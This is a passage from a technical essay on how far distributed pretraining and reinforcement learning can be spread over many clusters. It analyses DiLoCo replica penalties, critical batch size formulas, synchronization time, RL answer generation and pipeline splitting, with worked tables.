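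A developer in a hurry would use batches larger than these optima. Charles and colleagues found that DiLoCo's loss rises slowly as the batch size grows past the optimum, but they did not measure a critical batch size by counting the steps to a fixed loss.

### Holding the global or the local batch fixed

An experimenter who adds replicas can keep either the global batch or each replica's share of it fixed. A developer who adds clusters and keeps them all busy keeps each replica's share fixed, so the global batch grows and the run takes fewer steps.

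Douillard and colleagues tried both. With the local share fixed, they trained a 1-billion-parameter model on two and on four replicas, using the same total data, so the four-replica runs took half as many steps. The last column is an estimate from the other figures of how much more data four replicas would need to match two:

| Training tokens | Loss, ordinary training | Loss, 2 replicas | Loss, 4 replicas | Extra data for 4 replicas |
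|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 billion | 2.67 | 2.66 | 2.73 | about 65% |
| 100 billion | 2.52 | 2.51 | 2.54 | about 50% |
| 250 billion | 2.45 | 2.45 | 2.47 | about 30% |

Doubling the number of clusters would halve the training time if the model needed no extra data to reach the same loss. Because it does need more, doubling saves about 17% of the time in the shortest run and 35% in the longest. Longer runs lose less efficiency when replicas are added, just as they do when batches are enlarged in ordinary training. These estimates are rough because the published losses have only two decimals. They may also understate the savings, since Douillard and colleagues kept the outer learning rate at 0.4 throughout, and four replicas probably need a higher rate than two.

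Horoi and colleagues held the global batch fixed and went much further, to 128 replicas. They believe that no earlier work had gone much beyond 16 to 20. Their smaller model, with 178 million parameters, used a global batch of 524,000 tokens, and the larger one, with 512 million, used 2 million. The last two columns give the losses with H = 30:

| Replicas | Share per replica, smaller model | Loss, smaller model | Loss, larger model |
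|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 524,000 | 2.869 | 2.630 |
| 8 | 66,000 | 2.950 | 2.675 |
| 16 | 33,000 | 3.005 | 2.706 |
| 32 | 16,000 | 3.077 | 2.767 |
| 64 | 8,000 | 3.195 | 2.863 |
| 128 | 4,000 | 3.355 | not trained |

Each doubling raised the loss by more than the one before. With 128 replicas, the smaller model's loss was 16.5% higher than the 2.881 it reached with ordinary training.

Tiny local shares could explain some of this, because 4,000 tokens is only two passages, but they probably don't explain all of it. The larger model on 64 replicas had the same share per replica as the smaller one on 16, about 33,000 tokens, but its loss was 8.9% higher than in the single-replica run, compared with 4.7% for the smaller model. The number of replicas therefore seems to matter in itself, although a larger model may also need a larger share.

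### Variants that tolerate more replicas

Part of the penalty comes from DiLoCo's choice of optimizers. In slides on *MuLoCo*, Thérien, Huang and colleagues (2025) say DiLoCo's biggest problem is that performance falls as workers are added. MuLoCo uses Muon instead of AdamW for the local steps, which makes the replicas' updates more similar in shape. Horoi and colleagues changed the outer step instead. In each weight matrix, the averaged displacement is much larger in a few directions than in the rest, and their method, IsoLoCo, makes it equally large in all of the main directions.

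With 128 replicas, IsoLoCo reduced the smaller model's loss from 3.355 to 3.160. The percentages that Horoi and colleagues report imply a loss of about 3.18 for MuLoCo and about 3.13 for the two methods combined. All three are well above the 2.881 of ordinary training. IsoLoCo closed about two fifths of the smaller model's gap to ordinary training with 64 or 128 replicas, and nearly two thirds of the larger model's gap with 64. For the smaller model, though, each doubling of the number of replicas still raised the loss by more than the previous doubling.

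*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's newest version of DiLoCo, which deals with failing and mismatched hardware. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that chips of different generations, running at different speeds, trained models as good as those trained on a single type of chip. A wider range of clusters can therefore join a run.

At the end of 2025, Covenant AI was using another relative of DiLoCo to train Covenant72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, over the internet. According to Epoch AI, this method also sends only the most important part of each update. The run is good evidence that local-update training works on large models, but it gives little evidence of how much each added replica hurts training, because measuring that requires comparing runs with different numbers of replicas.

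### From eight replicas to ten thousand

Epoch AI used the results of Charles and colleagues to estimate what would happen with far more replicas. By its reading, going from one replica to eight has the same effect on the model as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If the penalty is a power of K, the exponent is

ln 1.5 / ln 8 ≈ 0.195

and 10,000 replicas would need 10,000^0.195, or about six times as much computation as centralized training. Epoch AI itself calls this extrapolation naive.

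The same assumption gives a formula for useful compute, meaning the amount of centralized computation that would produce an equally good model. K equal clusters supply K times the computation of one, and dividing by the penalty leaves

K / K^0.195 ≈ K^0.8

Ten thousand clusters would train a model about 1,660 times as fast as one cluster. Each doubling of the clusters would cut the training time by 43%, however many there already were, so a developer could make the time as short as it wished by adding clusters. Under the 2018 noise model, by contrast, training takes a minimum number of steps, however many clusters are used.

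The factor of 1.5 is an average over very different cases. In the formula that Charles and colleagues fitted, loss falls with model size N as N^−0.0985, and computation grows as N² when data grows along with the model. Offsetting a 1% higher loss therefore takes about 22% more computation. Going from one replica to eight then multiplies the computation needed to reach the same loss by 2.2 for the model with 35 million parameters, 1.5 for the one with 550 million and 1.3 for the one with 2.4 billion. Extrapolated to 10,000 replicas, these factors become more than 30, about 6 and about 4. The increase is smaller for larger models, and large runs matter most here.

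A formula with a floor fits the factor of 1.5 equally well. On the 2018 curve, the data needed to reach a given loss grows as 1 + B/B_crit. With a fixed local share, B grows in proportion to K, and a penalty of 1.5 at eight replicas implies that B reaches B_crit at 13 replicas. The two formulas then predict:

| Replicas | Penalty, power law | Penalty, floor | Speed-up, power law | Speed-up, floor |
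|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.14 | 1.07 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 1.31 | 1.21 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 64 | 2.3 | 5.5 | 28 | 12 |
| 10,000 | 6 | 715 | 1,660 | 14 |

At two and four replicas, the predictions differ by an amount of computation that would change the loss by only 0.3 to 0.4%. When Charles and colleagues used four formulas to predict the losses of their 2.4-billion-parameter model, the average errors were about as large, from 0.25 to 0.44%. Experiments with up to eight replicas are therefore too imprecise to show whether the speed-up is a factor of 14 or 1,660.

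The loss may rise faster than a power law predicts as replicas are added. Under a power law, every doubling of the replicas raises the loss by the same percentage, but in Charles and colleagues' results, the doubling from four to eight raised it most at all seven model sizes. The power law also predicted the held-out losses least accurately of the four formulas. The most accurate formula put the number of replicas into the exponent of model size, which makes the loss rise ever faster as replicas are added. With many replicas, this formula implies that bigger models do worse, so it can't reliably predict the loss at 10,000 replicas either.

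The 128-replica experiment is a harder test for the power law. The same conversion gives Horoi and colleagues' smaller model a penalty of 1.8 at eight replicas. A power law through that point predicts 3.7 at 128 and the formula with a floor predicts 15, but the measured losses give 24. By this measure, 128 clusters were worth about five, while 32 were worth about eight. However, the global batch was fixed, so each replica's share became tiny, and the result does not show what would happen with well-filled clusters.

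The same problem affects Epoch AI's estimate. Its losses come from runs at the best batch size, which grows only as K^0.34 for K replicas. With 10,000 replicas, the global batch would be about 23 times as large as with one, and each replica's share would be 1/440 as large. For the 2.4-billion-parameter model, that is less than one passage per replica. Most of the predicted speed-up would have to come from extremely short steps, which real clusters cannot achieve. If the developer gave each cluster a full share instead, the penalty would be larger than the formula predicts, but nobody has measured how much larger at that scale. Douillard and colleagues' runs with fixed shares also suggest a larger penalty. Doubling the replicas in those runs required roughly 30 to 65% more data, while Epoch AI's exponent implies 14% more computation.

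There is also a theoretical reason to expect a floor on the number of rounds. Suppose the local share, H and the learning rates stay fixed while K grows. Each replica's displacement depends on the random sample of text it received, so averaging more displacements brings Δ closer to its expected value. Once Δ is close enough, adding replicas hardly changes it, and the run still needs a certain number of rounds to reach its target. Retuning the learning rates can reduce that number, but curvature limits how far the parameters can usefully move in a round.

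The power law becomes implausible when extrapolated further. For a run of 15 trillion tokens on a million clusters, each processing 131,072 tokens per step, the penalty would be about 15 and the whole run would take about 1,700 steps, or 56 rounds with H = 30. Very few researchers would expect averaging replicas 56 times to produce a frontier model.

A floor almost certainly exists, but these experiments don't show how high it is for a large run. The example's figure of 13 replicas is for models with around half a billion parameters, trained on about 11 billion tokens of text. Frontier runs use over a thousand times as much text, and both the critical batch size in ordinary training and the number of replicas DiLoCo can tolerate rise with the length of the run. Finding the floor would require experiments with dozens or hundreds of replicas, a fixed local share large enough to keep each cluster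 busy, and retuning each time the number of replicas increases.

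## How many clusters can shorten a run

The time a run takes is the number of steps multiplied by the time per step. The 2018 curve gives the number of steps for any batch size, and K clusters that each process b tokens per step have a batch of K × b. For clusters that synchronize at every step, the training time is therefore

T(K) = S_min × (1 + B_crit/(K × b)) × (t + s)

Here t is the time a cluster spends computing the gradient for its local share, and s is the time synchronization adds to each step.

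### The terms of the formula

The product of the first two factors is the number of steps that K clusters need. S_min is the number of steps needed with an unlimited batch, and the bracket is the multiple of S_min that K clusters need.

The last factor is the length of a step. If a cluster performs R operations per second, the 6ND rule gives

t = 6 × N × b / R

*Power Lines* uses the same approximation and reports that it agreed well with measured times, since doubling the number of parameters doubled the time per step. Synchronization time depends on the model and the network, and is an input to the calculations below.

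No number of clusters can shorten the run below a floor of S_min × (t + s). When K equals B_crit/b, the batch size is B_crit, so the bracket equals 2 and the run takes twice as long as the floor. Doubling the number of clusters from there reduces the time by 25%, and doubling it again reduces the new time by about 17%.

The formula assumes equal clusters and a single B_crit for the whole run, although B_crit rises during training. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* derives the best constant value as the average of B_crit over the run. That result assumes that a batch that is too large is no worse than one that is too small by the same amount, which Merrill and colleagues themselves doubt.

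Timing tests alone can't confirm the formula. *Tula* (2026) covers image-recognition networks on 8 and 16 GPUs and finds that when each GPU's share of the batch is fixed, more GPUs get through the training data sooner despite the extra communication. But a larger batch always means fewer steps per pass through the data, whether or not the model learns as much from that pass, so measuring B_crit requires training to a fixed loss.

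### A model with 70 billion parameters

Consider an idealized run with these assumptions:

- The model has 70 billion parameters and needs 1.4 trillion tokens at small batch sizes (E_min), or about 5.9 × 10²³ operations.
- Each cluster has the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100 chips. By the specifications that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph list, an H100 performs up to 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at 16-bit precision. At 40% utilization, a cluster performs 6.3 × 10¹⁵.
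- Each cluster processes 65,536 tokens per step, which takes 4.3 seconds.
- B_20 is about 9.1 million tokens, from the data scaling law of Zhang and colleagues, and B_crit is five times as large, about 45 million. S_min is then about 30,800 steps.
- Synchronization takes no time.

| Clusters | Batch (tokens) | Steps | Tokens processed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65,536 | 21.4 million | 1.4 trillion | 2.9 years |
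| 139 (B_20) | 9.1 million | 184,500 | 1.7 trillion | 9.3 days |
| 693 (B_crit) | 45 million | 61,700 | 2.8 trillion | 3.1 days |
| 3,463 (5 × B_crit) | 227 million | 37,000 | 8.4 trillion | 1.9 days |
| Unlimited | unlimited | 30,800 | unlimited | 1.55 days |

Multiplying out the formula shows where the time goes. With s = 0, it becomes

T(K) = 1,074 days / K + 1.55 days

The first term is the time the run would take if the clusters shared the work perfectly. The second is a delay that doesn't change with the number of clusters. At 139 clusters, the first term accounts for 7.7 of the 9.3 days, and at 693 clusters the two terms are equal. Going from one cluster to 139 saves almost three years. Adding another 554 clusters saves six days, and adding 2,770 more saves 30 hours but triples the total computation.

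The upper rows of the table are more reliable than the lower ones because developers already use batches of 9 and 45 million tokens. *LIBRA* (2026) lists schedules from several production runs, including Llama 3, whose batch grew from 4 to 16 million tokens, and MiniMax-01, whose batch grew from 16 to 128 million. At 65,536 tokens per cluster, the largest of these batches would occupy about 1,950 clusters. Developers tuned these schedules by hand for each model, so the figures show only that the batches were workable.

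A batch of 227 million tokens is larger than any of these, so the last two rows depend on the shape of the curve far past B_crit. Experiments by Zhang and colleagues give some support for that shape. Their largest batch was 7.5 times B_crit for their smallest model, but only 1.5 times B_crit for their largest model. Letting the exponent of the batch size vary changed S_min by 4 to 13% across the five models. This error is small compared with the uncertainty in B_crit at 1.4 trillion tokens.

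The table also assumes that the developer has enough text to avoid repeating any. With 3,463 clusters, the run processes six times as much text as with one. A developer who had to repeat text would do worse than the formula predicts. For a pool of 1 billion tokens, *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* maps the lowest loss developers could reach with each combination of GPU count and deadline. Beyond a certain boundary, neither more GPUs nor more time improved the result.

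### What synchronization adds

If synchronization takes 60 seconds, each step takes 64 seconds instead of 4.3, and the floor rises from 1.55 days to about 23 days. With 139 clusters, the run takes 137 days instead of 9.3. With 693 clusters, it takes 46 days.

The number of clusters needed to meet a deadline changes even more. Solving the formula for K gives

K = (B_crit/b) / (T/T_floor − 1)

where T_floor is the floor. To finish in 30 days, a developer would need 38 clusters if synchronization took no time and about 2,260 if it took 60 seconds. The second deadline is only 30% above the floor, so most of the added clusters contribute very little.

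Overlapping the exchange with computation would help only slightly here. With complete overlap, each step would take as long as the slower of the two, 60 seconds, and the shortest possible run would fall from 23 to 21 days.

Local-update training avoids most of this penalty, but the formula doesn't apply to it. If its useful computation grew as K^0.8 without limit, there would be no minimum run time.

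### Changing the local share

The local share, b, affects the time in two ways. A larger share means fewer steps for a given number of clusters, but each step takes longer. The table keeps B_crit at 45 million and assumes that clusters stay at 40% utilization whatever the share:

| Local share (tokens) | B_crit/b | 139 clusters, s = 0 | Floor, s = 0 | 139 clusters, s = 60 s | Floor, s = 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
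| 16,384 | 2,770 | 8.1 days | 0.4 days | 456 days | 22 days |
| 65,536 | 693 | 9.3 days | 1.55 days | 137 days | 23 days |
| 262,144 | 173 | 14 days | 6.2 days | 62 days | 28 days |
| 1,048,576 | 43 | 33 days | 25 days | 61 days | 46 days |

If synchronization takes no time, smaller shares are always better in the formula, because many clusters can then work on a batch of moderate size. But on real hardware, a share of 16,384 tokens leaves each of the cluster's 16 chips with about 1,000 tokens, too few for the chip to run efficiently.

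When synchronization takes 60 seconds, giving each of 139 clusters a small share of the batch makes the run much longer, because the clusters must synchronize 645,000 times. Larger shares reduce that number, but past about 262,000 tokens per cluster, the longer computing time and the extra data cancel nearly all of the benefit.

In this table, B_crit/b ranges from 43 to 2,770 for the same model and critical batch size, so a claim that "only 693 clusters are useful" would have little meaning without the local share and the time per step.

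### Changing the critical batch size

The floor is inversely proportional to B_crit, and B_crit is uncertain for a run of this size. The next table returns to a share of 65,536 tokens and compares four possible values:

| Assumption | B_crit (tokens) | B_crit/b | 139 clusters, s = 0 | Floor, s = 0 | Floor, s = 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The limit stays at the OLMo plateau | 17 million | 256 | 11.9 days | 4.2 days | 62 days |
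| Published data law | 45 million | 693 | 9.3 days | 1.55 days | 23 days |
| Steeper law from the B_crit fits | 74 million | 1,120 | 8.7 days | 1.0 days | 14 days |
| Published law, tripled for a newer optimizer | 136 million | 2,080 | 8.2 days | 0.5 days | 8 days |

The first row is pessimistic because the OLMo branches were meant to find the largest batch that wastes almost no data. A run at B_crit uses twice the minimum amount of data, so B_crit should be higher than the plateau, although the branches' loose tolerance late in training could offset part of this difference. The last row assumes that the optimizer allows larger batches without reducing the data needed at small batch sizes.

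The floor varies by a factor of eight across these rows, but the time with 139 clusters varies by less than half. With few clusters, nearly all the time goes into work that can be divided efficiently among them, so an error in B_crit matters little. But such an error matters a great deal to a developer who wants to finish close to the floor.

Of all the assumptions, synchronization time affects the length of a run most. Raising it from zero to 60 seconds makes the run about 15 times as long at any number of clusters above one. Varying B_crit across its whole range changes even the floor by a smaller factor. Once a developer has a particular network and has chosen the share, B_crit is the largest remaining uncertainty.

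A developer can also lower the floor by training a smaller model on more text to reach the same loss. *Power Lines* shows that this can shorten the run, because each step involves less work and training on more text allows larger batches. If a model half the size needed 2.5 times as much text, the total computation would rise by 25%. By the data law, S_min would grow by a factor of 1.6, but each step would take half as long, so the floor would fall from 1.55 to about 1.3 days. The half-size model would have a lower floor as long as it needed less than 3.7 times as much text.

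### Larger runs

If data grows in proportion to parameters, a run with 100 times the computation has ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens. Under the data law, B_20 grows by a factor of 10^0.47, or about 3. If cluster size and local share stay the same, only about three times as many clusters can share the run before it wastes 20% of its data. They have 100 times the work to do, so the run takes about 34 times as long.

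The steps and the step time both contribute. The number of steps grows by a factor of 3.4, because the data grows faster than the batch, and each step takes ten times as long, because the model is ten times as large. In general, the time at B_20 grows as C^0.765 and the number of clusters as C^0.235, where C is the total computation. The table again leaves out synchronization:

| Operations | Parameters | Training tokens | Clusters at B_20 | Time at B_20 | Floor | Memory for one replica |
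|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²¹ | 7 billion | 140 billion | 47 | 7 hours | 1 hour | 56–140 GB |
| 5.9 × 10²³ | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 139 | 9.3 days | 1.55 days | 560–1,400 GB |
| 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 410 | 10 months | 53 days | 5.6–14 TB |
| 5.9 × 10²⁷ | 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 1,210 | 29 years | 4.9 years | 56–140 TB |

In Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, Erdil notes that runs rarely last more than six months, because the hardware and software would be out of date by the end of a longer run. By that standard, the third run takes too long at B_20. It could finish in about three and a half months at B_crit, with 2,040 clusters and twice the minimum data. The fourth run would be far too slow with any number of clusters of this size.

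The last column shows a separate limit, memory, because each cluster has to hold a complete replica of the model. The figures are four to ten times the size of the parameters alone. Sixteen H100 chips have 1,280 gigabytes in total. That is enough for the 70-billion-parameter model over most of the range, but the parameters alone of the 700-billion-parameter model take up 1,400 gigabytes. A cluster of this size runs out of memory somewhere between 64 and 160 billion parameters. In this idealized case with no synchronization time, models become too large for the cluster's memory before they take prohibitively long to train.

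A mixture-of-experts model reaches the limit with less total computation. Its computing time depends on its active parameters, but the cluster must store all its parameters.

Larger clusters ease both limits. If each cluster grew tenfold along with the model, to the power and memory of 160 chips, the time per step would stay at 4.3 seconds. The run with 700 billion parameters would then take about 31 days at B_20 on 410 clusters. Training time would still grow, because larger runs need more steps, but only by a factor of 3.4 for 100 times the computation.

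### The ceiling for large data centers

Batch size also limits training at a single site. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph asked how large a run could be if it had to finish in three months on hardware with fast, specialized connections. They simulated every way of dividing the work: splitting the batch, slicing each layer's matrices, and giving different layers or experts to different GPUs. They assumed the GPUs never fail, so their results are optimistic in that respect.

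For H100 chips, they found that utilization starts to drop seriously at about 2 × 10²⁸ operations, because the GPUs in larger runs spend too much time waiting for data. With enough extra hardware, larger runs are still possible up to about 2 × 10³¹ operations, where latency sets the limit.

That second limit follows from the minimum time a training step takes. Each step has to pass through the model's layers in order, forward to compute the loss and backward to compute the gradient. With 100 layers and two matrix multiplications per layer in each direction, a step requires 400 multiplications in sequence. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph allow 9 microseconds for each, including the delay between GPUs, so a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. At that speed, about 2 billion steps fit in three months. Training a model with N parameters on 20N tokens takes 20N/B steps, where B is the batch size in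 tokens. With a batch of 4 million tokens, the largest model that can be trained in three months therefore has roughly 430 trillion parameters.

This limit has the same form as the floor of T(K). If B is the critical batch size of the 2018 model, dividing the data by B gives S_min, so the shortest run is again S_min multiplied by the shortest possible step. That step is much shorter in a data center, which can divide one replica among more and more chips until only latency remains. A cluster of 16 chips needs 4.3 seconds to process its share for the 70-billion-parameter model. At 3.6 milliseconds per step, that model's 30,800 steps would take under two minutes. No one could supply the hardware for such a run, but the comparison shows that the 1.55-day floor comes from the size of the clusters and their shares as much as from the critical batch size.

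A training run on the small clusters could use at most about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations within the three-month deadline, even with unlimited clusters, no synchronization time and enough memory. That is roughly five orders of magnitude below the latency limit for a large data center.

The two ceilings also depend differently on batch size. If the batch size is the same for all run sizes, doubling it doubles the largest run that small clusters can finish. It quadruples the largest run in the data center, because the shortest step there depends on the number of layers and not directly on the number of parameters. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph stress that this sensitivity makes their estimate uncertain by one or two orders of magnitude.

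Much therefore depends on how fast the critical batch size grows. They assumed that it rises as C^(1/6). Their argument is that a better model is harder to tell apart from the true distribution of text, so finding a useful direction for the next step takes more samples. The critical batch size should then be inversely proportional to the loss that the model could still eliminate, which falls as C^(−1/6) in well-proportioned runs. The law of Zhang and colleagues implies faster growth, and a 2024 study by DeepSeek found faster growth still. Epoch AI recalculated the data-center limit with the law of Zhang and colleagues, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph did so with DeepSeek's:

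| Growth of batch size with computation | Largest efficient three-month run in a data center | Small clusters, 100 times the computation |
|---|---|---|
| C^0.17, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph | 2 × 10²⁸ operations | 2.2 times the clusters, 46 times as long |
| C^0.235, Zhang and colleagues | 3 × 10³⁰ operations | 3.0 times the clusters, 34 times as long |
| C^0.33, DeepSeek | 3 × 10³³ operations | 4.5 times the clusters, 22 times as long |

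The choice of law changes the data-center limit by a factor of more than 100,000, but the slowdown for small clusters by a factor of only about two. One reason is that the last column covers a single hundredfold increase, while the data-center estimates extrapolate across many. The other is that small clusters have to process a larger model at every step with the same number of chips, and faster growth in the batch size does not shorten that step.

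## Work for extra clusters that does not enlarge the pretraining batch

All the limits so far apply to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. A developer with more clusters than the pretraining batch can use may give the extra clusters other work. Some of that work speeds up the training of one model, some improves the model, and some produces more models. The most important case is reinforcement learning, which usually follows pretraining, because much of its computation is easy to divide.

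### Generating answers and learning from them

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, a checker scores the attempts, and the optimizer makes high-scoring answers more likely. In GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common method, the model writes G answers to each of P problems. If answer i earns a reward r_i, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, its weight in the update is

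A_i = (r_i − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If two of eight answers are right, each right answer gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every weight is zero, so the group contributes nothing to the update.

Clusters can generate answers without communicating with one another. They need the model's current parameters, but not the gradients and optimizer data that take up so much memory in training. The updates still happen in sequence, as in pretraining, because each one changes the model that generates later answers.

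Generating an answer also takes a minimum amount of time. A model writes one token after another, so several clusters can't split one answer between them. At an assumed 50 tokens per second, a 16,000-token answer takes more than five minutes.

Spreading the answers thinly also wastes hardware. A chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for each new token, but one reading can serve many answers at once. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated that a 110-billion-parameter model on four chips takes only 2.3 times as long to write 32 answers together as to write one. Dividing those 32 answers among 32 such groups of chips would therefore finish the job only 2.3 times as fast.

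### A critical batch size for reinforcement learning

Li and colleagues, who work at Tencent, adapted the 2018 definition of the critical batch size. Let K*(B) be the fewest updates, on average, that reach a chosen score with B answers per update, after retuning for each batch size. The critical training batch is the smallest B for which

K*(B) ≤ 2 × (the lowest K* at any batch size the developer can use)

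If the 2018 curve holds and nothing caps the batch size, this equals B_crit, measured in answers instead of tokens. Li and colleagues gave no value for it, but they tested how far the batch can grow with the number of updates still falling in proportion.

They used GRPO to train a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters on 4,853 mathematics problems, with eight answers per problem and one update per batch. The number of problems per batch ranged from 64 to 4,096, and the learning rate rose with the square root of the batch size. The table shows what it took to score about 77% on two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition, always on the same hardware:

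| Answers per update | Updates | Answers used | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 200 | 102,000 | 13.6 |
| 1,024 | 120 | 123,000 | 11.9 |
| 2,048 | 60 | 123,000 | 9.5 |
| 4,096 | 30 | 123,000 | 8.8 |
| 8,192 | 15 | 123,000 | 8.4 |
| 16,384 | 12 | 197,000 | 14.7 |
| 32,768 | 6 | 197,000 | 14.0 |

With 512 to 8,192 answers per update, runs that had used the same number of answers scored within about one percentage point of each other. The two largest batches needed 60% more answers than the reference run, which used 1,024 per update. That figure is rough because Li and colleagues evaluated the models only at intervals. The run with 16,384 answers per update had already reached 79.6% at the evaluation they counted, so the true increase may be smaller.

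The results show falling efficiency but no minimum number of updates, since the last doubling of the training batch, from 16,384 to 32,768 answers, still halved the number of updates. Taken literally, the definition puts the critical training batch at 16,384 answers, because that run took twice as many updates as the fastest, but this is only because the experiment tested no batch larger than 32,768.

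The learning rate matters here as it does in pretraining. With 2,048 answers per update and the learning rate still set for 1,024, the run needed 67% more answers. Li and colleagues retuned only the learning rate, and they acknowledge that this may partly explain the failure at large batches. In a second experiment, with a different model and an older method, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), efficiency held from 256 to 2,048 answers per update and broke down at 4,096.

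The hardware stayed the same, so the 29% time saving from raising the number of answers per update from 1,024 to 8,192 came from using the chips better. The experiment did not test adding clusters, but its step counts allow a rough estimate of the effect. An update with 1,024 answers took about six minutes. If eight times the hardware could process 8,192 answers in the same time, the 15 updates would take an hour and a half instead of 12 hours. In practice, communication and waiting for the longest answers would reduce the gain.

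### Several updates from one batch of answers

Generating answers takes a lot of compute, so developers often take several optimizer steps on each batch of them. In *Two Clocks*, Li, Quan and colleagues (2026) took eight steps per batch while training a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model on batches of 512 to 8,192 answers. They used the 2018 formula for data to describe the number of answers needed. As they raised the learning rate tenfold, the critical batch size fell from about 9,300 answers to 4,000 and then 1,900. They set the learning rates by the square-root rule, under which larger batches take fewer but longer steps. Longer steps lose more progress to the curvature of the loss function, and a higher learning rate increases that lost progress. Tuning the rate separately for each batch size might allow larger batches.

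Even with one step per batch, 4,096 answers per batch required 20 to 45% more answers in total than 512. In the Tencent experiment, the run with 4,096 answers per update also used 20% more than the run with 512, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. A difference of that size can go unnoticed within a band of one percentage point in the score. The models in the two studies also differed twentyfold in size, so neither study gives a number that developers can safely apply to a frontier model.

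### INTELLECT-2

Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-1, has also tried spreading generation over the internet. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, describe how it trained a 32-billion-parameter model with one trusted training cluster and a network of volunteers' machines, more than 800 of them according to Epoch AI. Each round had four stages:

1. The training cluster sent out the current parameters, 62 gigabytes, through relay servers. This took 14 minutes on average.
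2. The volunteers' machines wrote 16 answers to each of 256 problems.
3. Validators checked a random sample of the answers for signs of tampering or of a different model, usually within a minute.
4. The training cluster took eight optimizer steps, each on 512 of the 4,096 answers.

Because the stages overlapped, the training cluster learned from answers written by a version of the model at least two rounds old. In a preliminary test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, answers up to four rounds old worked as well as fresh ones. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) reports, from tests on models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, that training stability depends on both the age of the answers and the learning rate. A developer whose slow network delays the answers may therefore need a lower learning rate.

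The volunteers' machines did about four fifths of the computing, and the training cluster did the rest. Jaghouar and colleagues give the ratio between the two as 4.5 in one place and approximately 4 in another.

A ratio this high is surprising at first, because training on a token takes about three times as much computing as generating it. If the training cluster used every answer, generation would need less computing than training. A ratio of four implies a dozen or more generated tokens for each one used in training, unless the figure measures chip capacity instead of the operations performed. Discarded answers could explain much of the high ratio, because the system dropped groups of answers that were all right or all wrong and kept generating until it had a full batch.

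Harder problems push the ratio up. If the model solves a problem with probability p, a group of 16 answers is useless with probability

p¹⁶ + (1 − p)¹⁶

Almost every group is useful at p = 0.5, but at p = 0.01, 85% of groups contain no correct answer, so the machines must generate nearly seven groups on average to get one that contributes to the update.

Adding volunteers would hardly have shortened this run, because the training cluster needed about 22 minutes per round and was almost always busy. To finish sooner, Prime Intellect would have had to enlarge that cluster or add others, and the critical batch size for training would have limited the speedup. Extra volunteers could instead have generated more data to supply harder problems for the same number of updates.

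INTELLECT-2 scored 78.8% on the 2024 AIME problems, against 76.6% for the model it started from, and hardly improved on the 2025 problems. Its score for following instructions fell by two points. The original model had already gone through reinforcement learning, which left less room for improvement. The run is good evidence that scattered machines can supply the answers, but we can't conclude much from it about how far training on those answers improves a model.

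### More answers for a better model

A developer who has reached the critical batch size can still improve the model by having it generate more answers for reinforcement learning. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), runs with larger batches at first improved more slowly for the same amount of compute, but reached higher performance in the end. The largest run, which took 100,000 GPU-hours, used 2,048 problems per batch.

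In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for the best way to divide a fixed total of answers between more answers per problem and more updates. The best number of answers per problem rose with the total and then leveled off, with no further gain beyond 512. The extra answers made the model more consistent on easy problems and turned up rare correct solutions on hard ones. They conclude that parallel and sequential computing "are not interchangeable", because the model also needs enough updates to learn from its answers.

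### Splitting one model across clusters

In pretraining, a developer can also split one replica across several clusters, most simply by putting some of the model's layers on each. Each cluster passes its results to the next, and the gradients travel back in reverse order. This adds chips to each replica without adding replicas, so it doesn't enlarge the batch.

The immediate benefit is more memory, so the 700-billion-parameter model that was too large for one cluster of 16 H100 chips would fit on 5 to 11 such clusters.

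The gain in speed is limited because each cluster must wait for the previous one's results. If a replica processed its whole share at once, only one of its clusters would be working at any moment. The developer therefore divides the share into m portions, so that the first cluster can start on the second portion while the second cluster handles the first. With p clusters of equal speed, and ignoring communication, this makes the computing faster by a factor of

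p × m / (m + p − 1)

Four clusters and 12 portions give a factor of 3.2. With 12 portions, even an unlimited number of clusters couldn't exceed 12.

Splitting a model also shortens synchronization, because each cluster exchanges gradients only for its own layers. The earlier 70-billion-parameter run, with 60 seconds of synchronization per step, would take about 52 days on 556 clusters if each held a full replica. Grouping the clusters into 139 replicas of four would reduce that to about 35 days if synchronization fell to 15 seconds, and the run would process a third less text. On a fast network, the developer could get a similar benefit without splitting the model by giving each cluster a smaller share of the batch.

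These estimates leave out the results that pass between layers. For a model that represents each token by 8,192 two-byte numbers, a share of 65,536 tokens adds about 1 gigabyte in each direction per step, which is small compared with the 140-gigabyte gradient of the whole model. Epoch AI, citing a 2023 method called SWARM, explains that larger models suffer less from this traffic because doubling a model's width doubles the data passed between clusters but quadruples the computing. Pluralis Research, a company that trains models over the internet, compressed the data up to 100-fold and trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way. That run used roughly a thousandth of the computing of the largest models in 2025, so it is still unclear whether the method would work at the frontier.

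Splitting each layer across distant clusters is much harder than giving each cluster a group of whole layers. A model with 100 layers might need 400 exchanges between clusters for each portion of text if every layer is split. At 30 milliseconds each, those exchanges would add 12 seconds of delay. Dividing the whole layers among four clusters requires six crossings, which add about 0.2 seconds. Splitting a model either way can shorten a training run or make a larger model possible, but it doesn't change the minimum number of training steps.

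### Separately trained experts

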